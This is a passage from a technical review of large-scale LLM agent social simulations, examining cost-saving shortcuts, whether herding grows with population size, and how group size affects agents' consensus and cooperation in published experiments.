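By the standard formula, a divergence of 0.094 is at least as large as the difference between a 50–50 split and an 83–17 split. The error at 10,000 agents corresponds to the difference between 50–50 and 64–36. The increase may not be due to the number of agents, because the share of agents called fell at the same time and the researchers switched to a different model for the two largest runs. The published confidence intervals are extremely narrow (0.0938 to 0.0942 at 10 million agents), but they reflect only the number of agents, not variation between runs.

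At 10 million agents, 46% of the population ended with a different attitude than in the full simulation. This may not matter to someone who only wants the totals, but it matters more for herding, because the weights in step 3 depend only on the agents' fixed profiles. An agent with ten distrustful neighbours gets the same attitude as one with ten trusting neighbours if their profiles match. In the largest run, more than 99.7% of agents got their attitudes this way in each round. The audit corrects the totals but not the agents' attitudes, so errors from step 3 carry into the neighbours' next prompts. APS could therefore come close to the right totals while losing most of the influence between neighbours, and comparing totals wouldn't reveal the loss.

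Zheng and colleagues also tried simpler methods, each with 10,000 agents and 15,500 calls. When every agent in a cluster took the most common answer among the sampled members, the divergence was 0.167. When agents instead drew their answers at random from the sampled distribution, much as archetypes do, it was 0.016, close to APS's 0.011. Copying the majority does worse because it makes a cluster that is split 60–40 unanimous. That would be a serious mistake in a study of conformity, because the method itself would create the agreement that the researcher is looking for.

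Any method that calls the model for only some agents must either assume that similar agents answer alike or check that they do. Otherwise, as Zheng and colleagues show, two models could give the same answers for every agent the program calls and opposite answers for all the rest, and nobody could tell which model the simulation had used.

### Grouping by place in the network

Copying is less dangerous if the agents who share an answer also have similar surroundings. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, present a system called TopoSim that forms new groups in every round. It compares agents on their position in the network, their current stance, their resistance to changing it and the stances they see around them. Two agents can share a call only if

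$$\max\left(\frac{d_{\text{position}}}{\epsilon_1},\ \frac{d_{\text{stance}}}{\epsilon_2},\ \frac{d_{\text{resistance}}}{\epsilon_3},\ \frac{d_{\text{exposure}}}{\epsilon_4}\right) \le 1$$

where each $d$ is a difference between the two agents and each $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that the researcher allows. Because of the maximum, one large difference is enough to keep them apart. The program calls the model for the most central member of each group and gives the others the same update.

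In an echo chamber simulation, sharing model calls saved 43% of the tokens with 50 agents and 77% with 500. On OASIS, with 196 real user profiles, it saved over 90%. Measures of opinion division and clustering mostly stayed within about 0.1 of their values in the full run. Individual agents were reproduced less accurately. The share whose opinion trajectory exactly matched the full run was 32% with 50 agents and 54% with 500. The savings continued up to 10,000 agents, which makes sense because a larger population contains more near-duplicates.

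Accuracy depends heavily on how the agents are grouped. In a test with 50 agents, TopoSim's average error on the measures of division was 0.14. Standard clustering on the same information gave 0.31, hardly better than random groups at 0.34, and grouping by stance and resistance alone gave 0.68.

Xu and colleagues also replayed a real discussion among 206 users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. With shared calls alone, the simulated attitudes drifted away from the real ones in later rounds. One possible reason is that agents who receive the same update become more alike and so are more likely to share the next call too, while separate calls would have kept introducing small differences. The drift disappeared when the researchers also ordered and shortened each agent's incoming messages by how much influence each sender had on that agent.

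Zheng and colleagues tested a version of TopoSim at much larger sizes and found divergences of 0.150 with 10,000 agents and 0.191 with 10 million. But their version replaced the tolerance rule with standard clustering into a fixed number of groups, the same change that doubled the error in Xu and colleagues' own test. The figures therefore probably overstate TopoSim's divergence.

### Replacing the model

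The most radical shortcut is to use the language model only to produce training data or tables, and then run the simulation without it. Guan and colleagues did this in Light Society, the framework they used to simulate a billion agents. They had a language model play out 100,000 encounters between an influencer and a follower, with varying profiles and opinions. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether the follower would end up agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

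Their 10,000 profiles can form 100 million such pairs, so the examples covered at most 0.1% of them, and the network had to predict the rest from similar cases. Guan and colleagues checked the network in a population of 10,000, where they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the language model's decisions with the network's. They report that opinions still moved in the same direction and by a similar amount. The billion-agent run was 100,000 times larger than this check. It also can't add evidence about individual persuasion, because the finding that highly educated agents more often persuade others comes from the language model's 100,000 answers, regardless of how many agents the simulation includes.

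Zheng and colleagues, whose team includes the first author of the Light Society paper, ran a comparison at larger sizes. Their version of the substitute had a divergence of 0.166 with 10,000 agents and 0.264 with 10 million. It received only an agent's profile and the round number, whereas the original also uses both parties' opinions, so part of the error may come from leaving out social influence.

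Light Society can also store the model's answers and reuse them for similar prompts. This resembles an archetype with $M = 1$. If the stored answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, every agent with a sufficiently similar prompt answers yes, even if new calls to the model would return no half the time.

*GenWorld* replaces the model with lookup tables. Its 196,608 agents represent the residents of Higashihiroshima, Japan. If 200,000 agents each made a decision every 15 minutes, one simulated day would take 19.2 million model calls. Looking up that many decisions in the tables takes about ten seconds. To build the tables, the program sorts people and situations into coarse categories and repeatedly prompts the model to score every option from 0 to 10. It then averages each option's scores and divides each average by the sum of the averages to get probabilities.

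However, treating scores as frequencies can make rare behaviour common, whereas archetypes with few calls tend to erase it. If the model gives one activity a 10 and five others a 2 each, the agents will choose one of those five half the time, even if the 2 meant "hardly ever". The researchers validated their synthetic population against the census and checked commuting distances against mobile phone data. These checks support the realism of the city, but they don't measure how closely the tables reproduce the decisions the model would make if it were called each time.

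A hybrid population, as in the simulator HiSim, uses a language model for a small core of users and conventional rules for everyone else. This suits studies of how a few prominent accounts behave. But if 1% of a million users are model-driven, the other 990,000 follow prewritten equations. Any herding among them comes largely from those equations, and adding more rule-based users reveals nothing new about language models.

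### Conversation

All of these shortcuts work best when an agent only has to choose from a small set of options, such as yes or no, five attitudes, three opinions, or six templates for the day. A program can average such answers or draw from their distribution, but it can't average two conversations, and copying one agent's words to thousands of others would fill their feeds with duplicates.

An archetype could supply the probability that a pharmacist in Smallville accepts the party invitation, but it doesn't record who has told whom, so the programmer would have to write a rule for how news of the party spreads. Similarly, in the New York simulation, the language model determines whether people isolate, while a standard epidemiological formula determines who infects whom. The agents learn the number of local cases but not whether their neighbours are isolating, so they can't imitate them.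 *GenWorld* does generate social networks from shared homes, schools and workplaces, but its experiments don't use them.

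## Does herding get stronger as the population grows?

Agents may make similar choices because they follow each other or because the same model plays them all. To tell which, a researcher can give an option an arbitrary early sign of popularity and see whether later agents follow it, or run the same simulated society several times and see whether the outcomes differ. Social scientists developed both methods to study people, and the main experiments on herding among agents copy them.

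### One vote on a comment

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor spent five months giving some new comments on a news site one artificial up-vote, giving others one artificial down-vote and leaving the rest alone. Of the 101,281 comments, 95,290 were left alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, so only about 6,000 received an artificial vote.

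MIT News reported that the up-votes made the next reader 32% more likely to rate a comment favourably and raised its final score by 25% on average. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the down-votes led some people to add down-votes of their own and others to correct the rating, and that these two effects cancelled out in the long run.

Yang and colleagues repeated this experiment in OASIS. They took 116,932 real Reddit comments on the same seven topics, had a language model write posts to go with them, and gave each comment one like, one dislike or neither. Then 3,600 agents read and voted over 40 time steps. Comments that began with a like ended with scores close to those in the human experiment, but comments that began with a dislike scored significantly lower than in that experiment because agents added dislikes or withheld likes. Yang and colleagues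 conclude that agents are more prone to herding and that people have a "stronger critical mind".

The conclusion about people depends on the website. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on Reddit itself, on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and checked the scores four days later. A single down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5.15% and of comments by 37.4%. An up-vote raised the score of posts by 11.02% but had no significant effect on comments. (These averages are rough, since a few items with enormous scores dominate them.)

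Ranking probably explains some of the difference from the 2013 result. According to Glenski and Weninger, the earlier site ordered comments only by time, while Reddit moves low-scoring comments down the page. A down-voted comment on Reddit therefore loses some readers, including those who might have corrected the vote. OASIS imitates Reddit, where people's response to a down-vote looks more like the agents' than it did in the 2013 study.

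The simulated comments also had far fewer readers. According to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*, the comments in the 2013 experiment received more than 10 million views and 308,000 ratings, or about 100 views and three ratings each. In each step of OASIS, about 360 agents acted and read one post each, for 14,400 readings in 40 steps, and there were 21,213 posts. Even if the researchers ran a separate simulation for each topic, the average post was read fewer than five times. The test therefore mostly measures how one agent reacts to one visible vote, with little opportunity for that reaction to influence other agents.

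With so few readers, the artificial vote could also make up much of the final score. Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own votes before the analysis, but Yang and colleagues define the score as up-votes minus down-votes. If their score includes the artificial vote, a comment that nobody read would still count as evidence of herding.

### From 100 agents to 10,000

In their second test, Yang and colleagues varied the population size. The posts were false statements, such as the claim that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. This time the posts themselves started with a like, a dislike or neither, and agents could comment as well as vote. Another model, GPT-4o, then rated each comment from 1 (fully accepts the statement) to 10 (completely rejects it).

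With 100 agents, the three groups of posts drew about the same amount of disagreement. A gap appeared at larger sizes, and with 10,000 agents, comments on initially disliked posts were clearly more critical than comments on the other posts. An initial like made no difference. The researchers conclude that herding gets stronger as the number of agents grows, and that large groups steer agents towards correcting errors.

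But the experiment added posts at the same rate as agents. The table shows the effect on an average post. The readings and comments are calculated from the published settings and the number of new comments per step. The last column also assumes that comments are independent and ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

| Agents | Posts | Readings per post | Comments per post | Comments in each of the three groups | Smallest gap between groups that would stand out from chance |
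|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 219 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 140 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2,191 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 1,290 | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | 21,919 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 13,930 | 0.06 points |

A post got about seven readings and two comments at every population size. Each agent acted about three times and read about 15 posts, whether the population was 100 or 10,000. The larger population produced a hundred times more data but hardly changed what each agent experienced.

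Suppose an initial dislike always raises disagreement by 0.3 points. That effect would be indistinguishable from noise with 100 agents but obvious with 10,000. The published analysis is even noisier because it computes a separate average for each time step. With 100 agents, each group's average at each step covers only about five comments, so two groups would have to differ by more than three points for the difference to stand out. Herding may therefore seem to emerge in larger populations only because they make an existing effect detectable.

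But Yang and colleagues also report a noticeable increase in average disagreement, which more data alone would not cause. The increase could be a real effect of population size. For example, agents were able to request a list of trending posts, and the most popular of 21,919 posts probably has more votes than the most popular of 219. It could also be chance, since the smallest run produced only about 420 comments on a small sample of statements.

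The recommender makes the small run even harder to interpret. Under the ranking formula printed in the paper, one dislike puts a post below every post without votes. With 100 agents, the recommender kept the top 50 posts, and 30 new ones arrived in each step. Disliked posts would have dropped out of the top 50 by the third step unless likes from other agents raised their rank. The published curves follow all three groups through the run, which suggests that the program penalized dislikes less than the printed formula does. If the program did follow the formula, the group that showed the effect also had the fewest comments.

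A fairly simple experiment could test whether herding emerges in larger populations or is only easier to detect there. The researchers could divide the 21,919 posts among 100 separate simulations of 100 agents each and pool the comments. This would yield as much data as the 10,000-agent run while keeping each agent in a population of 100. A gap in the pooled data would mean the original result was a matter of detection, while a gap only in the large run would mean population size itself had an effect. At the speeds Yang and colleagues report, the 100 small runs would take about 17 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 7.5 hours for the large one.

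An experiment could test whether herding gets stronger in a larger population by keeping the 219 posts and increasing only the number of agents. With 10,000 agents, each post would have nearly 700 readings instead of seven.

The second test may also not measure herding. All its statements are false, so an agent that becomes more critical after seeing a dislike also becomes more accurate. It may be following the crowd, or it may be taking the dislike as a hint to check the claim. Adding true statements would help distinguish the two, because an agent that merely follows would also reject a true statement that someone had disliked.

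### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In a different human experiment, people's choices accumulated on a fixed set of items. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

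The researchers divided the second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting from zero. Ordinarily, a song has only one chance to become a hit, so nobody can tell how much luck it had. With eight worlds, the researchers could see the effect of luck in how much the hits differed from one world to another. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random arrangement and then with the most downloaded songs at the top. Both times, seeing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and the effects were greater with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

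Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have been trained on them, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

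The researchers tested 13 models, one model per population. Each model played 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents under weak influence, who saw the counts beside titles in random order
- eight worlds of 720 agents under strong influence, who saw the counts with the most recommended songs at the top

Their first measure, divergence, shows how far influence moved a world away from the agents' independent judgement. If $p_w(i)$ is song $i$'s share of all recommendations in world $w$, and $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ is its share in the independent world, the divergence is

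$$D_w = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

The researchers first add half a recommendation to every song so that no share is zero. $D_w$ is 0 if the shares are the same in both worlds. Under strong influence, models without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.62. If the logarithm is natural, that is about the value you would get if 48 songs had equal shares in one world and only nine or ten of them split all the recommendations equally in the other.

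A high divergence doesn't prove that luck decided the outcome, because all eight worlds might have moved towards the same songs. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\ \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\big|\,p_j(i)-p_k(i)\,\big|$$

Multiplying $U$ by 24 gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to go to different songs to make two worlds match. For the non-reasoning models, this fraction was 7% without influence ($U$ = 0.0029) and about 70% under strong influence ($U$ = 0.0292). Under strong influence, the same model produced largely different hits in each world, even with the same songs and the same kind of personas.

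All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent judgement under both kinds of influence. The average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as either GPT-5 or people. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also tended to diverge less (rank correlation −0.55 under weak influence and −0.85 under strong).

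### How long an early lead lasts

Hashemi and colleagues also compared how well a song's share of the recommendations is predicted by its share in the independent world and by its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. The table gives the correlations.

| Population | Weak influence: independent appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
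|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Agents on the same model share many preferences, so the first 30 would predict the rest fairly well even if no agent saw any counts. A high correlation with the first 30 therefore isn't enough to show herding. But if shared preferences were the whole explanation, independent appeal should predict popularity at least as well, since it comes from 1,440 agents rather than 30. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, independent appeal predicted almost nothing, and the first 30 agents determined the ranking for the next 690.

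People recovered from a misleading start more reliably than agents did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with independent appeal. Among the people in Music Lab, the later half agreed better in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among the agents, agreement rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

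A crowd can correct itself only if its members' own preferences are strong enough to outweigh the counts. When agents choose which lyrics to read, they have little information except a title, a persona with two favourite genres and a number showing what others liked. Letting them read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. Part of the herding therefore comes from limited attention, because agents can't recommend songs they never opened. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random raised divergence slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

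The comparison with people is approximate. Music Lab's participants listened to music and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also tended to choose songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, which most of the models did not. Part of people's response to the ranked list may therefore have been to position rather than popularity. If so, the true difference between people and agents is larger than the fourfold figure suggests. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this by putting the least popular songs first, and they say that a matched experiment on people is needed. The comparisons between models are more reliable because every model had the same songs and instructions.

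### From 720 agents to a million

The researchers split 168,480 agents, counted across all the models, into 221 separate worlds. No world with social influence had more than 720 agents. The large total makes the comparisons between models and conditions more reliable, but the study doesn't test herding in a large population.

The experiment also provides some evidence about smaller populations. Agents act one at a time and never return, so a world's state after its first 100 agents is exactly what a world of 100 would have produced. Each world therefore provides data for every population size up to 720. Hashemi and colleagues tracked both measures as agents were added. Unpredictability generally levelled off or fell, while divergence persisted but developed differently from model to model. Early values are noisy because they are based on few choices, but the results show no general sign that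 herding gets stronger as the population grows within this range.

What happens beyond 720 depends on how closely agents follow the counts. As a simple illustration, suppose that each new recommendation goes to a song with probability $(1-\lambda)q + \lambda x$, where $q$ is the song's independent appeal, $x$ is its current share and $\lambda$ is the weight of social influence. After $n$ recommendations, the expected gap between popularity and appeal is roughly proportional to

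$$n^{-(1-\lambda)}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, an arbitrary lead in a world of 720 agents would shrink to about 3% of its size by the time the world grew to a million, so the herding would be mostly a finite-size effect. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, about half the lead would remain, and if it is 1, the lead would never shrink. If agents favour the leading song by more than its share, the lead could grow. The weak self-correction among agents suggests that $\lambda$ is high for many models, but 720 agents are too few for us to tell whether a lead lasts or fades slowly.

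The calculation assumes that everyone sees the same counts and chooses among the same 48 songs, so that each newcomer adds to a growing record. In OASIS's test, new posts arrived as fast as new agents and no such record could build up. A large real platform has some of both, with a few items that everybody sees and many that hardly anyone does. (Choices that pass from neighbour to neighbour through a network follow different rules again.)

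Published simulations are also hard to compare because the largest ones tend to use small, cheap models, as OASIS's million-agent run did. In the song experiment, less capable models generally herded more. A million-agent simulation could therefore show more herding than a thousand-agent one only because it used a weaker model.

Running many agents at once, as large platforms do, could have the opposite effect. If the first 10,000 agents in a song world (about as many as acted in each step of OASIS's million-agent run) chose independently, without seeing any counts, the early ranking would reflect the songs' appeal rather than the chance choices of the first 30. Later agents might follow that ranking just as closely, but the same songs would become hits across the parallel worlds. To test the effect of size alone, researchers would have to run the early agents one at a time and use larger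 batches only once the counts had built up.

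## Do larger groups of agents find it easier or harder to agree and cooperate?

Two sets of experiments that varied population size seem to give opposite answers. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) found that groups above a certain size stop reaching agreement. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that the larger a population is, the more predictably it settles on one option. In both studies the two options were equally good, so agents had no reason to prefer one except to match other agents. How much of the group each agent sees explains most of the apparent conflict.

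### Choosing a side with everyone in view

De Marzo and colleagues gave half the agents an opinion named k and the other half an opinion named z. At each step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it the current opinions of all the other agents, listed under random names. The agent replied with the opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory and wasn't shown its own current opinion. The opinions had meaningless names because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", whatever the others think. The program also swapped the two letters at random to cancel any small preference between them.

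Let $m$ be the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for a unanimous group. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion roughly followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. Agents choose by coin toss when $\beta$ is 0 and always join the majority when it is very large.

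A small majority can grow only if agents choose its opinion more often than its current share. Suppose 60% of the group hold the first opinion, so $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1.5$, the next agent chooses that opinion 65% of the time and the majority tends to grow. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figure is 55% and the majority shrinks. The threshold is $\beta = 1$. The same formula appears in a simple physical model of a magnet, in which atoms line up only below a certain temperature.

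Above that line, the majority grows until the net agreement $m^*$ satisfies $m^* = \tanh(\beta m^*)$. For $\beta = 1.5$, $m^* \approx 0.86$, which means 93% of the group holds one opinion and 7% holds the other. Agreement doesn't reach 100% because each agent still has some chance of picking the minority opinion.

Full agreement therefore needs luck, and the amount of luck depends on the size of the group. When $\beta$ is fairly large, the minority's share is about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters. If that number is around one or less, the last dissenter will soon switch and the group will be unanimous. Setting it to one gives the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive from the size of random fluctuations:

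$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

With $\beta = 1.5$, we should expect full agreement only up to about $N = 20$ agents. A group of 200 with the same majority force would have about 14 dissenters at any time, and they would almost never all switch to the majority at once. Above that threshold, the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with $N$.

For most of the models, the majority force $\beta$ also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which the falling $\beta$ meets the rising threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did not reach agreement in any of 20 runs with 50 agents.

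The researchers compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents only read a list and had no relationships to maintain.

### Newer models and the missing tally

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models, some of them much newer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities however long the list was. DeepSeek's majority force stayed at about 1.9.

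| Model | Critical size for unanimity (De Marzo and colleagues) | Critical size for a lasting majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | About 30 (version 3) | About 1,600 (version 3.3) |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 | – |
| DeepSeek-chat | – | No limit |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | – | No limit |

The two columns measure different things. Itkin looks for the group size at which $\beta$ drops below 1 and even a partial majority can't last. For DeepSeek, $\beta$ never drops below 1, so the right-hand column shows no limit. But by the stricter condition, a majority force of 1.9 produces unanimity only up to about 45 agents. A group of 10,000 would end up with about 97% on one side and some 270 dissenters, which is overwhelming agreement in a study of public opinion but a failure if all the agents must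 take the same action.

The two studies also explain the fall in majority force differently. De Marzo and colleagues suspected that long lists might be hard to count, so they asked the models for the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo had hardly followed majorities, yet on nearly balanced lists of 501 letters it was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4o. They concluded that the social wording of the prompt was responsible. Itkin added one sentence to the social prompt, telling GPT-4o how many agents held each opinion. GPT-4o's majority force then stopped falling with group size, and Itkin concludes that the model has trouble reading the list.

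Both results make sense if the model can identify the majority when asked to, but doesn't reliably identify it when asked only which opinion it wants to support. Another of Itkin's tests fits this explanation, since GPT-4o's performance didn't decline with $N$ when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common.

The critical group size therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt, and is unlikely to be a general limit on societies of agents. De Marzo and colleagues tried five prompt wordings, and two of them produced a very different response curve for Llama 3 70B. Many simulated platforms also show every agent the like counts, and a similar tally removed the limit for GPT-4o.

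### Meeting two at a time

Flint and colleagues used the naming game, which researchers developed to study how a community can settle on a shared word without anyone in charge. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random. Each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice, and both gain 100 points if the words match or lose 50 if they don't. The prompt includes both players' words and the points from the agent's last five meetings, but no mention of a wider population.

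An agent with such a short memory can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each model and pair of words, the researchers made a table of the model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then ran the simulations from the table without calling the model. This shortcut loses far less accuracy than most shortcuts used on large platforms, because the table covers every memory an agent can have. In one check against the model's live answers, with a memory of three meetings, 4 of 64 states differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance.

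The tests covered four models and eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". With every model and word pair, one word became more likely to win as the population grew. Above a certain population size, it won every run that reached agreement. That size was 2 for "short" and "tall" on Llama 3.1 70B, and about 10,000 for "Black" and "White" on Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

Populations didn't always settle on the word that single agents preferred. Flint and colleagues call a preference that arises from the interaction a collective bias. A single Llama agent with no memories leans towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more lean towards "gay", so a test on one agent, or even on five, would have predicted the wrong winner. The four models had almost the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", yet populations on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" while those on GPT-4o and Llama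 settled on "his".

Agents can develop a collective bias because they make their first choice with an empty memory and base all later ones on experience. If agents drop one word after a single mismatch but keep the other through several, the second word can win even if fewer agents start with it.

When Llama agents were choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", larger populations failed more often to settle on either word.

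### Why chance matters less as N grows

To explain the predictable outcomes, Flint and colleagues used mean-field theory, which replaces the individual encounters in a very large population with averages. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents in memory state $k$. It changes according to the rate equation

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

The sum counts the agents that enter state $k$, and the last term counts those that leave it when they next meet another agent. A meeting between an agent in state $i$ and one in state $j$ has probability $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the first agent is in state $k$ afterwards. The table of word choices determines every $P_k(i,j)$. The equation has no random term, so the same starting population always leads to the same outcome.

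It has two simple resting points, one where every memory contains only the first word and one where every memory contains only the second. A consensus is stable if a few dissenters would soon conform, and unstable if their word would spread. For most models and word pairs, either both consensuses are stable or only the eventual winner's is. If both are stable, the starting point determines which word wins. For "less" and "more" on Llama, both are unstable, which explains why large populations keep using a mixture.

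In a finite population, chance can also push the group past the tipping point. Suppose the favoured word will win unless its share of the first choices falls below 47%, and that agents start out choosing evenly. Among 24 choices, the share typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points, so it falls below 47% about 40% of the time. Among 10,000 choices, the typical difference is half a point, so the share almost never falls that low. The weaker word's wins are therefore a finite-size effect, because they become rarer as the number of choices grows.

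Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, gives a formula for the transition. In this version of the game, a speaker sends a word to a listener, who then leans a little further towards that word. The favoured word wins with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-bNh/\alpha}}$$

where $h$ is the speaker's slight bias towards the word, $b$ is the number of words in each message, and $\alpha$ is how far one message moves the listener. Take $b = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$, a bias that raises a 50% choice to 50.25%. The favoured word would win 54% of the time with 8 agents and practically always with 800. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, populations of 8 agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" varied from run to run, and populations of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

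So a bias too small to notice in one agent becomes easier to see in larger populations of this kind. This is the reverse of the song experiment, where a few early choices left a public record that could steer everyone who came later. In the naming game, all agents start together and each choice reaches at most one other agent.

A population may take a long time to reach its predictable outcome. If neither word has an advantage, Tanaka's theory predicts that the number of interactions before consensus grows with $N^2$, so each agent needs about a hundred times as many meetings when the population is a hundred times larger. Experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that, in populations of 50 to 150, the growth rate also depends on how randomly the model picks its words. Flint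 and colleagues report that when one word has a clear advantage, the number of meetings per agent levels off in large populations.

But even their minimum is more interaction than some large simulations include. Their test for consensus covers about six meetings per agent, whereas ordinary agents in OASIS's million-agent run acted an average of 0.6 times each. A population can look divided simply because the run ended before its agents had interacted much.

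### What changes when the group grows

The two experiments differ in several ways, and the first row of this table is probably the most important.

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Flint and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent reads | The current opinion of every other agent | Its own last five meetings |
| The prompt in a larger population | Longer | The same |
| A slight preference for one option | Cancelled by swapping the letters | Left in place |
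| Test for agreement | Everyone holds the same opinion | 98% of recent meetings match |

In the naming game, an agent can't tell whether it belongs to a population of 10 or 10,000, so it behaves the same way in both, and a larger population only reduces the effect of chance. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, adding agents lengthens the list each agent responds to and changes how it responds. Flint and colleagues also point to this difference between local and global information.

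The test for agreement widens the gap. If 98% of meetings match, about 1% of choices can still be for the other word. By De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a group of any size reaches that level with a majority force of about 2.35, but a group of 10,000 would need about 4.6 to be unanimous. A group of 10,000 with a majority force between those values could therefore meet the 98% threshold without being unanimous.

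Researchers could test this explanation by showing each agent 20 randomly chosen opinions instead of the full list. If list length is the cause, the majority force should stop falling as the population grows. It would also be a more realistic experiment, because users of a large platform see a limited feed rather than everyone's opinion. (A recommender doesn't choose posts at random, of course, so a feed could still give agents a distorted picture of the majority.)

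Coordination can be hard even when the prompt stays the same length as the group grows. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studies a guessing game in which players get feedback only on the group's combined result. Both people and agents did worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for agents. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, and more of them did so in larger groups, which left fewer players to coordinate. No agent did this, and the agents kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the answer, so each was trying to correct a total that the others were also changing.

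### Cooperation in groups of 4 and 64

In a social dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each individual gains by letting the others do it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested three such games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, players contribute to a pot that doubles and is then shared equally.
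- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource, such as a forest, that can collapse if they take too much.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and then turned them into programs, which played the rounds in place of the models. Half the prompts were for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, with several synonyms for each. The resulting 9,216 programs could play in groups of up to 256 with almost no compute. Each program received the number of players who had cooperated but not their identities, and the programs couldn't communicate.

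Willis and colleagues measured welfare on a scale from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of 4, whatever the mix of selfish and collective ones. In groups of 64, they reached only about 50%, even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies maintained high welfare at all group sizes, so group size alone doesn't explain Gemini's low welfare.

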